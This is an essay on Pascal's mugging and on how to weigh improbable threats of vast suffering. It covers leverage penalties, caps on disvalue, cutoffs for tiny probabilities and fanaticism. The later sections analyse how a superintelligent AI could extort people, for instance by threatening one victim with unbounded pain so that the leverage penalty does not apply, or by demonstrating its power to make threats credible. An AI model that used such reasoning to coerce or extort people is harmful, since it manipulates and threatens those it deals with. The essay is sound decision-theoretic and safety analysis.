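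Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that suffering would matter more even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, because someone in agony urgently needs help, while a happy person who never comes into existence misses nothing. He adds that giving pleasure and suffering equal weight would make it right in theory to torture some people for the pleasure of others, if the pleasure were great enough. On the Epicurean view, which he takes seriously, pleasure is greatest when all pain is absent, so no pleasure could match extreme suffering.

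Shulman suspects that people who had felt extreme pleasure as well as extreme pain would give suffering less priority. Vinding replies that evolution may also have biased us the other way, by making us so attached to staying alive that we are too willing to accept suffering. Both arguments explain how we might have come to hold a moral view without showing that the view is wrong.

The comparison also affects how a superintelligence might influence others. If pleasure and pain took the same resources to produce and mattered equally, an AI could offer to create happy minds as easily as it could threaten to create suffering ones. If the same resources produced ten times as much pain as pleasure, a threat would have ten times the effect of a promise on someone who added up the two. One of Shulman's readers expected hardware built for pleasure and hardware built for pain (dolorium) to appear in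 the same futures, because rivals could threaten to produce dolorium to extort resources from anyone powerful who cared about pleasure and pain. Another asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

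## How to weigh a vast threatened harm that is very unlikely

Suppose a stranger demands something worth 1 unit to his target and threatens to cause 10^15 units of harm if she refuses. She thinks there is a one in ten billion chance (10^-10) that he has the power to do this, and she is sure that if he has it, he will use it if she refuses and won't if she complies. Her expected loss from refusing is 10^15 × 10^-10, or 100,000 units, while complying loses her 1 unit. By this calculation she should comply unless she thinks the chance is below one in a quadrillion (10^-15).

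These numbers are made up, but the same thing happens with any threat if the claimed harm is large enough and the probability does not fall in proportion. Most people who have written about the problem think she should refuse, but they disagree about which part of the calculation is wrong.

### Yudkowsky's version and Bostrom's

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* is about how an AI might assign probabilities. One formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, measures a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the starting probability, so a hypothesis with a 20-bit program starts at about one in a million. But a very short program can describe an enormous number, so the size of a threat to kill that many people does little to lower its probability. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point,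 a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and a 1. Multiplying the number of people his stranger threatens to kill by that fraction would hardly reduce it.

A person would dismiss the threat and keep the five dollars, but an AI might have no separate sense of what is reasonable that it could use to check its calculation.

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* uses smaller numbers and an offer instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that this is much less likely, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

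The mugger then claims to have magic that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the magic is real and the mugger would use it to keep any promise he made. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 10^18 happy days, which have an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may be assigning the same probability to every promise, however large. If he had kept lowering the probability as the promise grew, as he did when they were discussing money, the mugger might never have found a large enough offer. Pascal's two figures also imply a one in ten chance that the mugger, if his magic were real, would use it as promised.

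Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small, because he would give a stranger's claim to such magic a probability below one in 10^18. He was concerned with numbers that grow faster than any reasonable probability shrinks. If possible harms grow this fast, an agent that adds up probability times harm over every possibility gets a sum that never settles on a value, and it cannot compare any two actions.

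Physics limits how many minds a superintelligence made of ordinary matter could run, so it could not carry out threats as large as those Yudkowsky imagined. But 10^25 minds around a single star would be more than enough for a threat like Bostrom's.

### Less belief in larger claims

We have ordinary reasons to doubt larger threats more. Carrying one out would take more power, which fewer agents have. A liar can name any number and has a reason to name a big one. A commenter on *Pascal’s Muggle* added that a more powerful being is less likely to want five dollars.

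The weight a threat deserves depends heavily on how quickly belief in it should fall as the threatened harm grows. Suppose a stranger threatens 1,000 units of harm and the threat has a one in 10,000 chance of being real, so refusing has an expected loss of 0.1 units. The stranger then raises the threat to 10^15 units, a trillion times as much. The rules in this table are made up.

| How the probability falls as the claim grows | Probability of the larger threat | Expected loss from refusing |
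|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 10^-4 | 10^11 |
| Tenfold for each hundredfold rise | 10^-10 | 100,000 |
| Tenfold for each tenfold rise | 10^-16 | 0.1 |
| A hundredfold for each tenfold rise | 10^-28 | 10^-13 |

A target who follows the second rule becomes more sceptical each time the threatened harm increases, but she still ends up paying. She can safely ignore the size of the harm only if the probability she assigns to it falls at least in proportion as the harm grows.

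The complexity rule does not guarantee this. If a stranger claimed power over a googol lives (10^100), the rule would make his story improbable enough only if the story took at least about 332 bits to describe, and a full account of his powers might well take that many. If he claimed power over a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a few words are enough to specify a googolplex.

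One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* appealed to the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. If the chance that exactly N people exist were at least 1/N for every large N, the total would be infinite, so on the whole the chances must fall faster than 1/N. Another commenter replied that they need not fall smoothly, because a number that is easy to describe can be far more probable than its neighbours, and a mugger can choose such a number.

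### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to believe a threat less in proportion to the number of people it would harm. If one person's decision settles the fate of a million others, few people in that population can be in that position. Someone who knew only that they belonged to the population should put the chance that the decision was theirs at roughly one in a million. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. More victims make the harm larger and the claim less likely by the same factor, so someone making a threat gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

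One commenter illustrated a similar idea with a lottery. On a vast planet, one person wins, and an official comes to her door to check her identity card. A tiny proportion of people have dressed up as officials to steal cards as a prank, but the planet is so large that they vastly outnumber the one real official. The winner should keep her card, even though the visitor may be genuine.

The penalty's drawback is that it can outweigh any evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars and tears open the sky when his target scoffs. She accepts that he has astonishing powers but still cannot believe that he will save that many people. No experience could convince her, because it would always be more likely that her brain had malfunctioned. Later, a colleague shows her a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the data. She rejects it because it would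 allow humanity to have a googolplex descendants, and the penalty makes it too improbable that people alive today could influence so many lives.

Yudkowsky found a partial remedy. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger's claim is true than when it is false, the target should multiply her probability by a billion. The result is still absurdly small, but multiplying it by the number of lives at stake gives an expected gain of a billion lives, so she should hand over the money. Her decision would then depend on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the claim. Yudkowsky thought this behaviour fairly sensible but disliked that she would pay while almost certain that paying was pointless.

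The penalty also does not eliminate the expected gain. Someone who assigns a chance of exactly one in N to saving N people would save one life on average by paying five dollars. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the target haggles, offering a penny to save one five-hundredth as many people. The penalty makes that claim 500 times likelier, so paying the penny would also save one life on average. To avoid such results, he proposed using the complexity rule and the leverage penalty together, and called the proposal "recent and weak even by my standards".

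Readers soon found gaps in this penalty. One reader imagined someone running a googolplex simulated worlds one after another and offering a few people in each the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in every later world. Since a fair number of people would get such an offer, great leverage would not be rare, and the penalty would not apply.

Another described a computer that runs an immense number of happy minds, each of which sees a floating label identifying it as a mind in the computer. Anyone who sees no label knows they are not one of those minds. Seeing no label is very strong evidence, and it gets stronger as the number of minds grows, so it cancels the penalty. That leaves only the chance that such a computer exists, which is far higher than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky conceded that this sounded like a problem he had not considered.

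The penalty also gives less protection against an AI on Earth than against a stranger with magic. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and Yudkowsky supposes the part of the universe we can reach might one day support 10^80 centuries of life. He estimates that, before considering any evidence, the chance of being one of the early humans on whom that future depends is around 10^-68. But he thinks looking around a room on Earth provides enough evidence to overcome those odds. A target who agrees already believes she lives at a time when a few decisions could affect astronomical numbers of minds. If an AI near her plausibly claims that it could fill a star system with minds, the penalty gives her little further reason to doubt it.

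### Possibilities that cancel

Pascal's Wager is the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A common objection is that some other god might reward only atheists. Similarly, the stranger might cause the harm because the target paid him. If he is equally likely to cause it because she refused, the two possibilities cancel and she should keep her money.

The two chances would have to match very closely for refusing to be the better choice. In the opening example, if the chance of harm is higher after refusing than after paying by only 1 per cent of the original 10^-10, refusing still has a net expected loss of 1,000 units. The difference would have to be less than one part in 100,000 of the original chance.

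Yudkowsky sees no reason why the two probabilities should match, since the stranger's words are evidence and are unlikely to support both possibilities equally. In the comments on his 2007 post, one person noted that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another doubted that this applies to someone with such an obvious reason to lie. If paying is slightly more dangerous, the target should refuse, but her decision would rest on a difference of perhaps one in a trillion, about which she knows almost nothing.

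In a related reply, a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* accepted that tiny chances of vast effects matter but pointed out that ordinary good deeds have them too. Giving five dollars to charity might slightly improve humanity's whole future, and the commenter thought this a better bet than paying the mugger. The commenter admitted that the reply works less well when the person asked to pay is also the one threatened with harm. Following it would also mean choosing between charities by guessing at their most distant effects.

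### A cap on disvalue

In the 2020 forum discussion about the maximum level of suffering, one person argued that a reasonable set of values would limit how much any pain could count. Otherwise, a single creature that could suffer without limit would become "Pascal's hostage", and whoever controlled it could demand almost anything from anyone who cared about it.

Such a cap limits how much the target counts suffering, whereas a ceiling limits how much the victim can feel. If she counts no harm as more than a billion units, the opening threat has an expected loss of 10^9 × 10^-10, or 0.1 units, so she can refuse.

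Decision theory gives the cap some support. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* observed that the function in Savage's theorem always has a limit. Perhaps another victim does not always make things worse by the same amount. The commenter compared harms to speeds, which do not simply add. Someone moving fast can always throw a ball forwards, but the ball's speed still has a limit.

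Others objected that people should not change what they care about just to make a calculation come out well. A defender of caps replied that changing one's probabilities is worse, since probabilities are supposed to describe the world. Some people may already have capped values. One commenter reasoned that a human brain can be in only so many different states, so in an enormous population most people would be near-duplicates, and he was unsure how much he cared about duplicates. Bostrom would disagree, since he argues that two identical brains in pain contain twice as much pain as one.

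The cap has disturbing consequences when the harm is likely. Suppose a target must choose between a billion units of harm for sure and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a million billion units and a 10 per cent chance of none. With the cap at a billion, the gamble's expected harm counts as only 900 million, so she should take it, even though it would very likely make the harm a million times worse. A gradual limit would avoid a sudden cutoff but would still favour such gambles once the harms were large enough.

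### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Many people would say that a one in ten billion chance is too small to bother with. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled way to ignore such small chances. It suggests that very small probabilities may violate a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, but says that any definition of "small enough" remains somewhat arbitrary.

A common reason for following expected value is that wins and losses average out over many gambles. They will not average out if each gamble pays off once in ten billion tries and a person can take only a few thousand in a lifetime. This gives a rough reason to ignore very small chances and some idea of where to draw the line, though the line would depend on how long someone expects to live and which gambles they count together.

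A rule of ignoring very small chances can give different answers depending on whether threats are considered separately or together. Suppose a target ignores every chance below one in a billion, and a billion strangers each threaten her with an independent one in ten billion chance of disaster. She would ignore each threat, although together they give her nearly a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If she combined the threats first, she would take them seriously. If a billion people each ignored one such threat, they would all be following the rule, but there would still be nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

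Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* considered judging an action by its median outcome instead of its average, so that rare extremes don't affect the decision. But this also excludes some extremes that are nearly as likely as not. An action with a 51 per cent chance of a trivial benefit and a 49 per cent chance of an unimaginable catastrophe would rank above one with a 51 per cent chance of nothing and a 49 per cent chance of an unimaginable good.

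### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Applied to harms, it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough harm is worse than a modest harm for certain. Someone whom a mugger threatens with such a harm should therefore pay him if he convinces her that the chance is real.

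In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid this view. Their argument resembles the sequence from torture to dust specks, but the probability shrinks instead of the pain. Suppose someone is certain to suffer 1 unit of harm. A 99.9 per cent chance of 10 units seems worse. It seems worse still if that chance falls by another thousandth of itself and the harm grows tenfold again. After about 23,000 such steps, the chance has fallen to one in ten billion and the harm is a 1 followed by about 23,000 zeros. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this remote chance is worse than the certainty of 1 unit of harm.

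Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either give up transitivity or reject at least one step. Beckstead and Thomas call the second option timidity. It means that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the harm. A cap leads to timidity because once a harm is close to the cap, making it ten times larger adds almost nothing to its weight. A cutoff for tiny probabilities does so more abruptly, since the step that crosses it reduces a vast expected harm to zero.

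Hayden Wilkinson concludes in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is more plausible than its alternatives. He objects, among other things, that the alternatives can make a decision depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If the total badness of suffering has a cap, for instance, whether a target should pay to protect a trillion victims might depend on how much suffering there had already been in a distant galaxy. If that suffering had nearly reached the cap, a trillion more victims would hardly count. He also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may know that she would prefer the gamble whatever she learned about such events, but not prefer it before learning about them.

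Wilkinson's case depends on which of two implausible conclusions one finds harder to accept. He finds it harder to accept that remote events should affect a choice than that a one-in-ten-billion chance should decide it. Many people would find it easier to give up a general principle than to hand a mugger their wallet. But they should then be able to say which principle they are giving up, and giving up any of the candidates has consequences beyond muggings.

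Assigning the threat a lower probability avoids this choice, at least for muggings. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and completely certain if he claims he can do infinite harm. The paper presents this as the most promising way to justify refusing, given Beckstead and Thomas's result. The target can then accept every step in the sequence but deny that the mugger's threat has even a one in ten billion chance of being real.

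The essay concedes that assigning lower probabilities to large effects would not rule out every long-shot gamble, and that evidence might later overcome the initial scepticism. This scepticism also doesn't help when everyone knows the odds. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* gave the example of trading an 80 per cent chance of a very long life for a minute chance of a far longer one. Nobody's honesty is in question there, so the person still has to decide whether a minute chance can be worth so much.

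Some versions of Pascal's mugging don't involve magic, so confidence that magic is impossible is not enough to reject them. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint and relies on realistic estimates of how a small action might, with minute probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

### One victim and unlimited intensity

The leverage penalty depends on the number of people affected, so a threat that concentrates its harm on one victim may escape it. The commenter who described the lottery suspected this, noting that an enormously long reward for a small population might evade the penalty.

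Another commenter imagined a man announcing on television that he controls the simulation we live in. He promises an enormous number of years of happiness to everyone who sends him five dollars and as many years of pain to everyone who does not. One answer was that the penalty should count centuries of life as well as people, since something in the universe has to produce every moment of experience. A threat of a trillion centuries of pain would then get roughly the same penalty whether one mind suffered them or a trillion did.

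The critic tried again with an immortal prisoner on a self-repairing spaceship. One reply was that someone whose life will last that long should not expect to find themselves at its very beginning. Another reader doubted this, because later moments contain memories of earlier ones and so are easy to tell apart from them. Another reply was that a ship can last N years only if its chance of breaking down each year is roughly one in N or less, and nobody could have enough evidence of such reliability for an enormous N.

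These replies deal with duration, but extremely intense pain would not require many victims or much time. One participant looked for cases that escape the penalty and considered making a single human's life vastly better without lengthening it, but thought this was impossible. Another agreed that the reasoning fails if anyone can create that much value without a comparable number of minds to share it.

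Their exchange was about a better life, but one can derive a parallel result for pain. The penalty divides the probability of a threat to cause 1 unit of pain to each of 10^15 people by about 10^15, but it does not change the probability of a threat to cause 10^15 units to one person. An agent that knew its target reasoned this way would do better to threaten one victim with pain of unlimited intensity.

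Counting the hardware that produces the pain, instead of the people who feel it, could close this gap. Yudkowsky suggests something similar when he restates the penalty in terms of causes and effects in general. Whether it works depends on how intensity grows with the resources spent on it, which nobody knows:

- If intensity grows in proportion to hardware, pain 10^15 times as intense needs 10^15 times as much hardware, and the penalty cancels the increase exactly.
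- If each tenfold increase in hardware adds only one more human maximum (the made-up rule used earlier for a star's energy), the threat would need more hardware than the observable universe could hold.
- If intensity grows with the square of the hardware, about 32 million times as much hardware would be enough. The penalty would divide the probability by only 32 million, and the threat would keep most of its force.

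If the victim's capacity for suffering had a ceiling below the threatened amount, the agent could not carry out the threat. But to refuse on that ground alone, the target would have to be extremely confident that the ceiling existed and that no redesign of the victim's mind could raise it. If she were 99.9 per cent sure, the expected loss in the opening example would fall from 100,000 units to 100, and expected value would still favour paying. The arguments for a ceiling do not justify reducing her doubt to anywhere near one in a quadrillion. To refuse, she therefore also needs a cap, a cutoff for tiny probabilities or some other reason to doubt the threat.

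### What a demonstration of intelligence would show

A stranger in an alley has no way to prove that he can cause 10^15 units of harm, but a superintelligence could at least demonstrate some of its power by doing something no human could. How much this should change the target's mind depends on how much more likely the demonstration would be if the agent had the power it claims than if it didn't.

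If it is a million times more likely, the target's one in ten billion chance becomes about one in 10,000 (10^-10 × 10^6 = 10^-4). This table shows the resulting expected loss from refusing, assuming she is still sure that the agent would use its power only if she refused. The cap and the cutoff are the made-up ones from above, and the last row assumes that the harm is spread evenly over 10^15 victims.

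| How the target reasons | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| She counts the full harm | 100,000 | 10^11 |
| She caps harm at 10^9 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| She ignores chances below one in a billion | 0 | 10^11 |
| She also applies the leverage penalty | 10^-10 | 10^-4 |

The target loses 1 unit by paying, so the demonstration changes her decision from refusing to paying in the second and third rows. A cap or a cutoff would have protected her from a human mugger, but not from an agent that could offer real evidence. Under the leverage penalty she should still refuse, but if all the harm fell on one victim and she counted only people, her expected losses would be those in the first row.

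It would be hard for a demonstration to raise the probability by a factor of a million, though. Solving a famous mathematical problem would be strong evidence that an AI was intelligent, but an AI with no hardware beyond its own computer might solve it too. A target who already knew how intelligent the AI was would therefore learn almost nothing about its power to cause harm. If every AI with the claimed power could give a demonstration, and one in a hundred without it could too, the demonstration would raise the probability only by a factor of 100, to one in 100 million. An AI that was good at persuasion might also make its abilities look more impressive than they were.

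Yudkowsky thinks multiplying is sometimes too cautious. If he saw strong evidence for something he had thought almost impossible, he would ask whether his original probability had been a mistake, as well as whether the evidence was weaker than it looked. But the evidence has to be real. In one of his dialogues, the mugger argues that since his target would take him seriously after seeing the sky open, she must already give his story some minute probability, and that even this, multiplied by the number of lives he offers to save, would justify paying. Yudkowsky answers that an imagined demonstration is not evidence, and that people who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs may change their starting assumptions when something astonishing actually happens.

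A demonstration of power also doesn't show that the agent intends to use that power, or that paying would stop the agent from using it. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* made this point by writing as a second, friendlier being with the mugger's powers. No neutral party holds the money until the mugger keeps his promise, nobody stronger would punish him for breaking it, and he has no future dealings with the target to protect. The five dollars can't matter to him, so there is no reason to expect them to affect what he does.

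By that reasoning, the same evidence could make it more likely that the agent has the power and less likely that complying would make a difference. Suppose that before the demonstration, the target thought there was a one in ten chance that her choice would decide whether an agent with the power used it. Refusing would then have an expected loss of 10,000 units. If the demonstration also showed that the agent could easily take what it was asking for, she might lower that chance to one in 10,000. The expected loss would then rise a thousandfold, to 10 million units, instead of the millionfold it would have risen if the chance had stayed at one in ten. The expected loss would fall only if the chance dropped by more than a factor of a million.

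These defences apply only when the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky has complained that people use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. If the target of a threat had good reason to think there was a one in a hundred chance that an AI could torture millions of people and would do so unless she gave in, she should take the threat seriously, however strange it seemed and however many people it involved. Her reasons for refusing would have to apply to any credible threat, such as that giving in encourages further threats.
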